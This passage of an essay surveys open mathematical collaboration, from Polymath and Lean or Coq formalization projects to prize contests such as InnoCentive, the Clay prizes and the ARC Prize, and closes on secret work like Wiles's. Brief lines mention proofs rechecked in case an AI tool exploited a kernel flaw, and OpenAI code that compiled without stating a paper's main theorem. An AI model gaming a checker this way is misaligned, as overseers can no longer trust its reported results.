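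In each of the three cases, one person developed a new method. But mathematicians remember these cases because somebody eventually made a breakthrough, so they are not evidence of how often individuals make progress after a group has stalled.

### A bound overtaken by a proof

Polymath15 met its goal, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 made its main result obsolete. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain function equals zero only at real numbers, the points on the ordinary number line. Mathematicians can alter this function gradually by a process resembling the flow of heat. Once all the zeros are real, they stay real as the process continues. The *de Bruijn–Newman constant*, Λ, is the time from which all the zeros are real. The original function is at time zero, so the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Λ being at most 0.

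In January 2018 Brad Rodgers and Tao proved that Λ is at least 0. Nicolaas de Bruijn had shown in 1950 that it is at most 0.5, and Polymath15 lowered this bound to 0.22. The participants were narrowing the range of possible values and did not expect to reach zero. The proof that Alpöge produced with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, shows that Λ is at most 0, which combined with Rodgers and Tao's result means that Λ is exactly 0.

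### Why the projects stopped, and what replaced them

New projects stopped abruptly. Five of the sixteen date from between February 2017 and April 2018, and the wiki lists no numbered project after that. Participants and observers have offered several explanations, but nobody has tested them against each other.

Checking was one of the burdens of open collaboration. More contributors meant more mistakes, and Hartnett writes that the only safeguard was for a moderator to check all the work carefully. Kowalski checked the first Polymath8 paper line by line and found only one rather minor mathematical mistake, though the referees later found a few more. He gave much of the credit to Tao's guidance and warned that a similar paper without it could have serious errors, because authors might write separate sections without fully understanding the whole.

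Newcomers also struggled to catch up. Nielsen had raised this problem after the first week of Polymath1, which he contrasted with an online chess game in which a new player needed to know only the current position. Boris Bukh, who made important early contributions to Polymath1, stopped after a few days because it took too much time and he felt he was duplicating other people's efforts. Polymath8's division of labour eased this problem, but it left Wouter Castryck, who worked on the tuples, uncomfortable about being a co-author of a proof he did not understand in every detail.

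Credit was a greater worry for people without permanent jobs. Gowers had expected a public record to protect contributors, and it did show who had posted what. But hiring committees still had to decide how much credit a series of comments deserved. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor without tenure, joined Polymath8 knowing that the work might not count towards his promotion. Maynard accepted a similar risk, partly because the project built on a result he had already published under his own name. Contributors also made their mistakes in public, and colleagues told Pace Nielsen they were impressed with his bravery.

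Defenders of the format have answered some of these complaints. Tao told Aron that a project's leader need not be famous, only willing to put time and energy into keeping the discussion coherent. He also argued that Polymath8 had not crowded out other research, since many separate papers on prime gaps appeared while it was running. Bukh pointed out that an open project preserves small insights that would never become a paper. Gergely Harcos, who also took part in Polymath8, publicly posted several "proofs" of a claim that turned out to be false. He did not regret it, because he thought this was how mathematicians work. In these replies, the defenders make a stronger case about the value of the record than about careers, and none of them explains how a mathematician without a permanent post could join several such projects without risking their career.

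The format may also have depended on its timing. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Kittur called Polymath "a bit of a perfect storm" that arrived when people were experimenting with new ways to work together online.

Open collaboration has since returned in other forms. In December 2025 Tao described how people had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by combining existing literature, AI tools and discussion on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs for Erdős's problems. Tao had by then turned to proof assistants. In 2023 he started a project in which volunteers formalized a recent proof in Lean. Hartnett calls it a reboot of Polymath in which Tao no longer had to check the contributions himself.

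## Collaborations whose proofs are checked by computer

A proof assistant does most of the checking that Polymath moderators had to do. An organizer can therefore accept a proof from a stranger once the software has verified every step.

### From blueprint to finished proof

A project usually starts with a *blueprint*, a document in ordinary mathematical language that breaks a long proof into definitions and short lemmas. Bolan and colleagues explain that the standard blueprint software links each lemma to its Lean version and draws a colour-coded diagram showing how the lemmas depend on one another and the progress on each.

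Organizers then write the statement of each lemma in Lean and leave the proof blank. A volunteer claims a lemma, writes a proof and submits it. A server recompiles the project with the new proof, and if this succeeds, an organizer reviews the code and adds it to the shared version.

Volunteers can prove lemmas in almost any order. If lemma C follows from lemmas A and B, Lean lets a volunteer prove C from the statements of A and B before anyone has proved either. The volunteer doesn't need to know how the proof of A will work or what role C plays in the main theorem.

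The check depends on a small part of Lean called the *kernel*. Volunteers write in a convenient language, with commands that search for proofs automatically. Lean translates the result into a much simpler language, in which the kernel checks every deduction. If a search command has a bug and produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof came from a professor, a student or another program.

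### A proof that four experts had already found

The best-known project of this kind began with a result by a small expert team. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture concerns sets of numbers in which unusually many pairs have the same sum. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, form 45 pairs but only 17 different sums. Roughly speaking, the conjecture says that a set with so few sums must have a regular structure. Gowers, Tao and Ben Green had made progress on it in the early 2000s and then got stuck. In 2023 they proved it with Freddie Manners, who brought new techniques from probability theory.

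The four posted their proof on 9 November. Four days later Tao invited volunteers to formalize it in Lean. According to Hartnett, the doctoral student Yaël Dillies drafted a blueprint in 13 sections within a day, and Tao cut the proof into lemmas of about five lines, compared with about 20 in a typical paper. On 22 November he posted a list of 22 lemmas for people to claim. Near the end he had more volunteers than tasks, and someone finished one new task 46 minutes after it appeared. The project took about three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code.

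The difficulty of a step on paper did not reliably predict how much work it took in Lean. In slides for a 2025 talk, Bolan and colleagues report that the deepest parts of a proof can be surprisingly easy to formalize, while "obvious" steps can take real effort. In the Freiman–Ruzsa project, the last result needed was that the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} have no members in common. Tao (2023) concluded that writing the blueprint was as important as writing the code and required somewhat different skills.

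The formalization went quickly in large part because the proof used fairly elementary methods and Mathlib already contained most of the definitions. Volunteers still spent much of the first week formalizing entropy, because the rest depended on it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena project to promote Lean, warned at the time that other fields would be much harder. He argued that in parts of number theory, even stating the main theorems of recent papers would be an extremely long project (xenaproject, 2023).

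Later stages of the Freiman–Ruzsa project also moved more slowly. *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (Tao, 2025), posted a year and a half after the original project, reports that one goal was only about half done. The volunteers had reached another goal, improving a constant from 11 to 9, thanks to the "heroic efforts" of one contributor, Sébastien Gouëzel.

### What formalizers learned from the Liquid Tensor Experiment

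Checking a known proof can also help mathematicians understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist at the University of Bonn, challenged the Lean community to verify a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" vector spaces, part of their attempt to give algebra and analysis a common foundation. Scholze thought the theorem might be his most important, but he had small doubts about the proof and suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. A group led by Johan Commelin checked the part that worried Scholze most in about six months and finished the rest in July 2022.

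In a June 2021 post on the Xena blog, Scholze described what he had learned. The argument was correct apart from minor slips. Commelin had found that a simple, explicit construction could replace a much more complicated one. The formalizers also had to work through some convex geometry, which made Scholze realize that his proof worked by turning a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the integers.

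People found both insights because they had to spell out every step of the proof and ask which parts they needed, not because Lean confirmed that the proof was correct.

### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

The Equational Theories Project used the same methods to look for proofs that nobody had found. It studied *magmas*, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project set out to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

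Many of these are easy. The law *x* = *x* ◇ *y* means that combining *x* with any element gives *x*. It therefore implies *x* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *x*), since *y* ◇ *x* is just another element. To show that one law does not imply another, it is enough to find a magma that satisfies the first but not the second. For instance, take a magma with at least two elements in which *x* ◇ *y* always equals *x*. The operation is associative, because both (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* and *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*) equal *x*, but it is not commutative. The associative law therefore does not imply the commutative law.

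A single magma that obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 would refute 459,400 implications. Bolan and colleagues report that a computer search through all the magmas with up to four elements refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications, using only 524 magmas. The search took 165 hours of processor time. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human guidance, proved enough of the true implications that all the others follow from them.

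People chose the methods, wrote the programs and worked on the cases that the programs could not settle. When someone settled one implication by hand, another contributor might write a program to find others that the same trick could settle. People also studied computer-generated proofs for ideas they could reuse. But about two dozen false implications each needed their own delicate construction to refute them.

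| Date | Questions still open |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 22,028,942 |
| 1 October | About 3 million |
| 16 October | 362 |
| Late October | 238 |
| Late November | 138 |
| New year | About 30 |
| End of March 2025 | 4 |
| 14 April | 0 |

These figures come from several accounts, which may differ in how equivalent questions are counted. According to the 2025 slides, the participants completed the graph of implications within three months, but this presumably includes arguments that nobody had yet formalized.

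The early pace surprised Tao, the organizer, who called it "an insane additional level of speed" after 48 hours in the project's *Thoughts and impressions thread* (Tao, 2024). That same day Nicholas Carlini posted 19,000 automatically generated proofs, and raised the number to 54,000 within an hour and a half. Another participant, Shreyas Srinivas, objected that the format favoured people who think quickly, since others often found that somebody had already taken the task. Tao hoped that harder tasks would suit slower workers, but Hartnett recounts that many people had left by the time only a few hard cases remained. The end of the project looked much more like ordinary research, with a few people spending months on the same problem.

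More than fifty people contributed, and seven of the 34 authors describe themselves as unaffiliated. Bolan and colleagues credit the project's success to its precise goal, its numerical measure of progress, its many separate parts and the modest mathematics it required. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, so a method that failed on a hard case could still settle easier ones. Bolan and colleagues regret having too few maintainers at the start. The group developed its own theory of *free magmas* before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had one. They also suspect that, by using automated provers so early, they missed some interesting proofs that people might otherwise have found.

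These lessons are plausible, but they come from a single hand-picked project. One person could have run the search that refuted most of the false implications. The case for a crowd is stronger for the last few hundred questions, where participants needed methods that the organizers had not foreseen. One useful technique came from a contributor who joined later. Nobody has given the same problem and software to a team of five, so it is hard to say how much the larger group added.

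### The fifth busy beaver

The Busy Beaver Challenge is stronger evidence that a crowd can obtain a new result, because its problem had been open for decades. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols has at most ten instructions, each specifying what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some of these machines eventually halt when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. The fifth busy beaver value, *S*(5), is the most steps that any of the halting machines takes.

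In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the maximum, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would never halt. Allen Brady, who had worked out the maximum for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

Tristan Stérin launched an open online attempt in 2022. Contributors wrote *deciders*, programs that prove that whole families of machines never halt. The simplest kind checks whether a machine returns to an earlier configuration, with exactly the same tape, position and state, because it will then loop forever. Most of the others look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and that the machine can never leave.

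Checking was a serious problem before anyone used a proof assistant. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he said left only 43 machines undecided, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code were undocumented, so others could not easily verify the claim. For each result, the new group required a written proof that the method was sound and a reproduction by an independent contributor. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 400 people exchanged some 135,000 messages on the project's chat server. Most contributors had no academic affiliation, and many newcomers found the discussion overwhelming.

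In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys surprised the group with a proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. The proof lists 181,385,789 machines, enough to cover all the possibilities, and runs the deciders on them inside Coq. Most of the group had thought this would need too much computing. Thirteen machines required individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen had already formalized twelve of the thirteen proofs, and mxdys supplied the last.

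The result was new, and outsiders did much of the work. However, individuals and small groups made most of the discoveries and then shared them, and a single person assembled the final proof. That person built on two years of other people's deciders but also introduced new ideas. According to Blanchard and colleagues, even an informal proof would have been much more complicated without those ideas. Contributors also simplified and improved a technique from earlier work by one individual, Georgiev, and it settled more than 99.8% of the machines that simple loop detection did not. Open sharing clearly helped, and it seems to have mattered more than the number of people working at any one time.

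The project was also lucky that none of the five-state machines encoded a famously hard problem. At least one six-state machine does. A machine nicknamed Antihydra runs forever only if a certain sequence of numbers never has more than twice as many odd terms as even ones, a question that resembles the Collatz conjecture. Contributors had reduced the six-state problem to about 1,214 undecided machines by 2025, but they predict that nobody will ever finish it. They can still divide the remaining machines among themselves, but that does not help much if one is harder than everything they have already solved.

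### What the software does not check

Coq verified that *S*(5) is 47,176,870 according to the definitions in the code, but a person still has to read those definitions. For example, they count the final step, in which the machine halts. If they left it out, Coq would accept a proof that the answer is 47,176,869. Both proofs would be correct, but they would be about slightly different quantities. To make the definitions easier to inspect, mxdys put them and the theorem in a separate file of 121 lines, so readers who trust Coq can skip the other 38,000 or so lines.

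More abstract definitions are harder to inspect, so the Liquid Tensor volunteers included a folder of examples to show that their formal definitions behaved as mathematicians would expect. The examples are good evidence, but Lean can only verify the ones that somebody has thought of. Testing a formal definition of what an AI system "knows" against examples would have the same limitation.

Errors can also enter through software that surrounds the proof assistant. The Equational Theories volunteers formalized only 597,582 implications and refutations in Lean, about 2.7% of the total, because compiling proofs of them all would have taken too long. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest. Bolan and colleagues say that Lean could in principle check this step too, but it has not yet done so. A proof assistant's kernel can also contain a bug that lets through a false theorem, although this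 is rare. The project therefore used separate programs to recheck its proofs, partly in case an AI tool submitted one that exploited a flaw.

Checking a proof by computer does not show whether the question was worth asking. Buzzard found the mathematics of the Equational Theories Project boring, and the mathematician John Baez called it "a colossal waste of time". But the project's participants then came up with a construction called *magma cohomology*, and when Tao asked Baez, an expert in cohomology, whether he had seen it before, Baez said he had not. It is too early to tell whether other mathematicians will have a use for it.

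### Credit and famous leaders

Volunteers on these projects face a career problem similar to the one Polymath participants had. After the Freiman–Ruzsa formalization, Commelin pointed out that it was unclear how mathematicians would credit formalizers or how hiring committees would value their work. Tao offered to mention people's contributions in letters of reference. This helps people who have worked with Tao, but few organizers' letters carry as much weight. The Equational Theories Project published a separate document listing each author's contributions.

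The Busy Beaver group had less need to solve this problem, since few of its members were seeking academic jobs. Some members appear in the paper only under pseudonyms, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that welcoming anonymity helped people feel at ease. A group like this can recruit people whom the academic system does not reward at all, but it may struggle to attract professional mathematicians, because the work counts for little in their careers.

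Commelin also doubted that other projects would progress as quickly, because the high profile of Tao's project had attracted so much help. He was probably right about the speed, but fame is not enough to recruit volunteers. In 2023 Tao had suggested on social media that someone extend a small diagram of how algebraic laws imply one another. A few people found the idea interesting, but according to the 2025 slides by Bolan and colleagues, nobody volunteered. A year later he turned the same idea into the Equational Theories Project, with an organized way to contribute, and people began work within hours. He had also become better known among Lean users by then, so the effect of the organization is hard to separate from that of his reputation. The Busy Beaver Challenge managed without a leader of comparable fame, although press coverage brought it visitors.

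### When AI writes the proofs

Large language models played only a small part in the Equational Theories Project. They helped write software and complete lines of code, and in one case ChatGPT proposed a set of rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, they gave the participants no useful new ideas.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the turning point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2024, Tao had compared one of OpenAI's models to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own site, reports that by March 2026 he considered current models ready for serious use. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities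 certified a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had produced with Claude. It is about 450 times as long as the Coq proof for the busy beaver.

AI may also make formalization practical in fields where it used to take too much work. In September 2026, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recalled working on formalizing complexity theory years earlier and advising others not to try, because it was "too painful". Another reader suggested leaving the hard parts to language models.

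Volunteers therefore have much less reason to claim five-line lemmas. More of their work is now checking that the formal statements are right, since code can compile without stating a paper's main theorem, as some of OpenAI's code did in autumn 2026. Volunteers are well suited to this because they can compare a statement with its informal version without following the proof. But they need to know the subject well, which many tasks in the Equational Theories Project did not require.

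Volunteers can also maintain Mathlib's definitions, which every later proof depends on, and explain machine-written proofs. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people gained insights because they wrote the formal proof themselves. If AI writes a proof, someone may have to study it deliberately to learn as much. Tao and Damek Davis have since launched a contest to condense the 22 million equational results into a short "cheat sheet". Tao argued at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians need to start asking what their field's goals and values are, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

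People who can do this work may become harder to find. Proving small lemmas let newcomers learn Lean and become useful within days, and some of them went on to run projects. If AI proves all the easy lemmas, organizers will need another way to train the people who check the definitions.

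## Prize contests in mathematics, science and computing

A prize sponsor, like the organizer of a Lean project, receives work from strangers, but usually sees only finished work and pays only for success. Contest theory predicts that having more entrants lowers each one's effort but raises the chance of one exceptional entry. Two large studies of real contests provide evidence on who wins and how the number of entrants affects the results.

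### Problems that companies could not solve

Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 firms posted 166 scientific problems on InnoCentive, a website that offered cash for solutions. The firms included makers of drugs, chemicals and consumer products. Most had already tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories, some for years. More than 80,000 scientists could read the problem statements, and the firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them.

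The contests produced winning solutions to 49 of the problems, or 29.5%. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) used data on more than 12,000 scientists to study who won. They found that solvers were more likely to win the further a problem lay from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attributed to women's position outside the inner circle of the scientific establishment.

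Nearly three-quarters of the winners said they had based their entry at least partly on a solution they had developed earlier for something else. Through the contest, the firms found people who already had most of an answer, and they could not have found them by hiring more specialists in the problem's own field.

Scientists decided for themselves which problems to enter, so the finding about distance does not show that outsiders in general are more likely than specialists to solve a problem. Suppose 100 specialists and 1,000 outsiders read a problem. All the specialists enter, and five solve it. Only ten outsiders enter, because the others have no idea where to begin, and two solve it. Outsiders who enter then succeed 20% of the time and specialists only 5%, although a randomly chosen specialist is 25 times as likely to solve the problem as a randomly chosen outsider. The study therefore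 supports showing a problem to many outsiders, but not replacing a team of specialists with a team of outsiders.

Firms also selected the problems, and they had reason to post ones they could describe without revealing secrets and whose solutions they could test. A 29.5% success rate on such problems is little evidence of the success rate on problems whose solutions nobody knows how to test.

### When another competitor helps

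Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, the programming platform that later hosted the experiment on sharing code. An earlier draft, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, describes 645 problems and 9,627 groups of 15 to 20 direct competitors. About 15 groups worked on each problem, so the researchers could separate the effect of group size from the difficulty of the problem.

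If people try less hard when they have more rivals, adding competitors should lower scores throughout the group. Each extra competitor might also find an exceptional solution, which should mainly raise the best score. Boudreau and colleagues found both effects. Adding competitors made the best result worse on more predictable problems, where the loss of effort was the larger effect, and improved it on more uncertain problems, where the added chance of an exceptional solution was larger. They treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on several areas of knowledge, because the best approach was then less clear.

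The range of group sizes was narrow. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of 20 attempts is on average only 0.13 standard deviations better than the best of 15. The study gives good evidence that the two effects exist and that uncertainty changes the balance between them, but it doesn't show whether a sponsor should admit 20 people or 2,000. The data also cover only programmers who chose to compete. Anyone completely discouraged by rivals would not have signed up, so the true loss of effort may be larger than the data show.

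Open theoretical problems are very uncertain, so this evidence favours a large field of competitors. However, those on TopCoder worked for only about an hour, and lost effort does more harm on problems that need long preparation.

### A million dollars for a proof

Prizes for famous theorems attract many people who cannot win them. In 1908 the Göttingen academy announced the Wolfskehl Prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it received 621 attempts in the first year, all of them wrong. Wiles collected the prize in 1997, but he had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten, and inflation had eroded most of the prize's value.

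In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. It does not accept entries directly. A solution must first appear in a suitable publication, and at least two years must then pass while mathematicians look for mistakes and come to accept it. This leaves most of the checking to people who would have done it anyway and spares the institute the burden that the Göttingen academy faced.

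The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded one of its seven Millennium Prizes, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge is a version of the three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman posted a proof online in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians spent about three years filling in details, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. He turned it down, saying that Richard Hamilton, who had developed the method he used, deserved as much credit. Perelman had begun working on Hamilton's method in the 1990s, before the prize existed, and there is little sign that the money mattered at any stage.

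The second case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. Under the two-year rule, the institute cannot award the prize before late 2028. Alpöge's employer had its own reasons to want a famous proof, so the prize was probably not decisive here either. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also mentions an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. One version of Clay's Navier–Stokes problem allows such a force, so this result might also qualify for a prize.

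The money probably has so little effect because its expected value is small. A mathematician who spends ten years on one of these problems, with a 1% chance of solving it, can expect $10,000 from the prize, or $1,000 a year. A solution would bring fame and a choice of jobs even without a prize. The Clay prizes may have had more effect by publicizing the problems. They might have persuaded a few able students to enter a field, but a list of winners would not show this.

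### Erdős's cheques and the website that lists his problems

Paul Erdős published about 1,500 papers and posed far more problems than he could solve. He offered prizes for many of them, ranging from about $10 to $10,000. Endre Szemerédi earned $1,000 for his 1975 theorem that any set containing a fixed percentage of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. The density Hales–Jewett theorem, the subject of the first Polymath project, implies this result. Erdős also offered $500 for the discrepancy problem, which Polymath5 failed to solve.

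Erdős joked that anyone who earned his larger prizes would be working for less than the minimum wage, and some winners framed his cheques instead of cashing them. The amounts mainly showed how hard he thought each problem was. Such estimates help people decide what to work on, and an expert can provide them with very little effort or money.

Thomas Bloom's website now lists more than a thousand of Erdős's problems, with references and a discussion page for each. Most carry no prize, but the site has attracted amateurs, professionals and AI companies because it offers short problem statements, a public record of which ones are unsolved and an audience that notices solutions.

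In autumn 2025, people using AI tools found papers, not cited on the Erdős Problems website, that had already solved some of the problems it listed as open. That November, Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, produced a new proof of problem 124 in Lean. The proof was correct, but it settled only the version stated on the site, which was easier than another version that Erdős and his co-authors had published. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved problem 728 with little human help, after people had clarified its ambiguous statement.

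These early successes came mostly on problems that few people had studied. The obstacle was a lack of attention, which a searchable list may remedy more cheaply than a prize. The list also made the problem statements easier to correct. If a sponsor had offered $10,000 for problem 124 exactly as posted, Harmonic would have had a good claim to the money, though the harder question would still have been open.

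### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, is a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A program must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. It has two attempts, and only an exactly correct grid counts. François Chollet devised the puzzles to measure how well a system handles problems it has not prepared for.

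The target was 85%, and the sponsor had good evidence that it was possible. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public had solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the puzzles. Scoring costs very little. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), each program runs for at most 12 hours on four graphics processors. It has no internet access, so it cannot send the puzzles to a commercial model.

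| Year | Puzzles | Teams | Entries | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466* | 98,208* | 91.25% |

\* Includes a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games.

The 2024 figures come from ARC Prize (2024), the 2025 figures from ARC Prize (2025) and the 2026 figures from Faisal. The winning score fell in 2025 because the puzzles became harder.

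Teams submitted about 12 entries each in 2024, 10 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, so this rough measure of effort did not fall when the field grew much larger in 2026. The prize money also rose that year and the target came within reach, and either change could have offset the discouraging effect of more rivals.

#### Why the sponsor hides two sets of puzzles

During the contest, a public leaderboard shows each program's score on 120 hidden puzzles. The final result is based on a different 120. The second set matters because a team can submit many versions of its program and keep the one that scores best on the first set.

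Suppose a program has an 80% chance of solving any given puzzle. Its score on 120 puzzles will vary from set to set, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120), or about 3.7 percentage points. If a team submits 100 equally good programs with independent results, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 89%, and the team will appear to have passed the target. That program should score only about 80% on the second set. In practice, versions of one program tend to fail on the same puzzles, so the inflation would normally be smaller, but a sponsor that receives tens of thousands of entries still cannot ignore it.

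Chollet and colleagues warn that a model can do well on a hidden test partly because its training included many similar public puzzles. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the contest's numbering of colours, in which 3 stands for green, although they had given it only numbers and had not mentioned the contest. They could not tell how much this familiarity raised scores, but it can help a program reach 85% with less of the general ability that the puzzles are meant to measure.

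#### Publishing the code

Entrants in the ARC Prize keep their methods private during the contest but have to publish them to win. In 2024 MindsAI had the best score, 55.5%, but chose not to release its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. The 2025 rules required entrants to share their solution before they saw their final score, so a team could no longer learn how valuable its method was and then decide whether to keep it secret. MindsAI published its code that year and came third.

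NVARC, which won the next contest in 2025, built on the ARChitects' published method and added many artificial training puzzles. The ARChitects moved to a different kind of model and came second. The contest therefore uses final disclosure within each year and open reuse between years. This resembles the mixed group in the TopCoder experiment, but with a much longer private phase, and it lets entrants compete for a full prize before anybody copies them.

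#### The 2026 result

On 4 December 2026 the organizers announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the teams shared a $150,000 bonus and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25%, won about $450,000 in all. Chen also received the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize sets aside $275,000 for the Grand Prize and awards it for the best written account of a solution, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. This gives entrants a reason to explain their methods as well as release them.

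The contest met its target. It is less clear how far the prize caused this, because commercial models improved just as much. The best commercial model that the organizers had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 95.8% in November 2026. Some entrants also relied on models that others had trained. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using the open-source language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another revised their answers. Much of the work went into compressing the model to fit the permitted hardware, and Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than one discovery.

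There is some evidence of progress without large models. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is well above the previous year's winning score, though the two scores came from different sets of hidden puzzles.

On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with special supporting software, while the best contest entry scored 72.56% and a $700,000 prize went unclaimed. The contest's sponsor was paying for a public method that is cheap to run, which a company's private model does not provide, however well it scores. Requiring publication excludes some of the strongest competitors, and the sponsor has to decide whether openness is worth excluding them.

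### Turning finished mathematics into a contest

Tao and Davis's 2026 Mathematics Distillation Challenge is a contest to write the cheat sheet that most helps a language model determine whether one algebraic law implies another. Each cheat sheet may be at most 10 kilobytes long, and the results of the Equational Theories Project serve as the answer key.

Storing a yes or no answer to each of the 22 million questions would take about 2,750 kilobytes, at one bit per answer. An entrant therefore has to find rules that cover many cases. The organizers can score any number of entries automatically because the volunteers have already settled every question.

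This contest sets a numerical target for extracting the main ideas from a mass of proofs, a task that normally has none. But a list of crude shortcuts may help a model while teaching a mathematician nothing. The score measures how well the text helps a model answer a particular kind of question, so people will still have to read the winning entries to find out whether they contain any insight.

### What the successful contests had in common

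The ARC Prize and the firms that used InnoCentive both had fixed goals and an easy way to recognize success. Both also reached people with relevant knowledge whom the sponsors did not know. On InnoCentive, these people often brought a solution from another field, and in the ARC Prize, some knew how to make large models run on small machines.

The Clay prizes have equally clearly defined targets, but they do not bring the problems to the attention of anyone new. Almost everybody able to prove the Riemann hypothesis had already heard of it, and a proof was already certain to greatly improve the solver's reputation. A prize should make more difference for a problem that is obscure, unfashionable or owned by a company, since solving it would otherwise bring an outsider little credit. Most of InnoCentive's problems were of this kind.

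The evidence for these conditions is suggestive at best. Nobody has randomly assigned prizes to problems, and sponsors tend to offer prizes where they already expect them to work. The need for quick scoring has the firmest support, because arithmetic supports it as well as the cases. A sponsor with 98,208 entries who spent half an hour on each would need about 25 years of full-time work. Contests in alignment theory have had far fewer entries, but for conceptual problems such as ELK, experts had to judge each one by hand.

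## Small and secret groups in mathematics and cryptography

A closed group never has to read thousands of entries from strangers, but it goes without whatever they might have known. The table shows separately how many people found the main ideas and who could see the work before it was finished.

| Case | People who found the main ideas | Who could see unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles, 1986–93 | One | One colleague, in the last months |
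| Wiles and Taylor, 1994 | Two | Each other and a few referees |
| Mochizuki, until 2012 | One | Anyone who followed his progress reports, though few did |
| GCHQ, 1969–76 | Three, working mostly separately | Colleagues with security clearance |
| Public cryptographers, 1976–77 | Two, then three | Everyone, once the first two had published a partly finished idea |
| AI companies, 2026 | Often unknown | Company staff and a few people they consulted |

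### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A well-known conjecture held that every *elliptic curve*, a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation, is *modular*, meaning that it matches a highly symmetric function called a modular form. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet showed that any counterexample to Fermat's theorem would give rise to an elliptic curve that is not modular. Proving the conjecture for a large enough class of elliptic curves would therefore also prove Fermat's theorem. Andrew Wiles, a Princeton specialist in elliptic curves, started working on such a proof that summer.

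Wiles later said that anything to do with Fermat attracted too much interest, and that he could not have concentrated for years with people watching. Simon Singh, who wrote a popular history of the theorem, suspected that Wiles also feared a rival might hear about a nearly complete proof and finish it first. Wiles published some earlier work in small instalments so that he would still seem busy with other things.

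Wiles kept the work secret from almost everyone, but his wife knew, and in January 1993 he told a colleague, Nicholas Katz. Wiles then went through his calculations in a graduate course without mentioning what they were for. The students soon dropped out, which left Katz to check the work.

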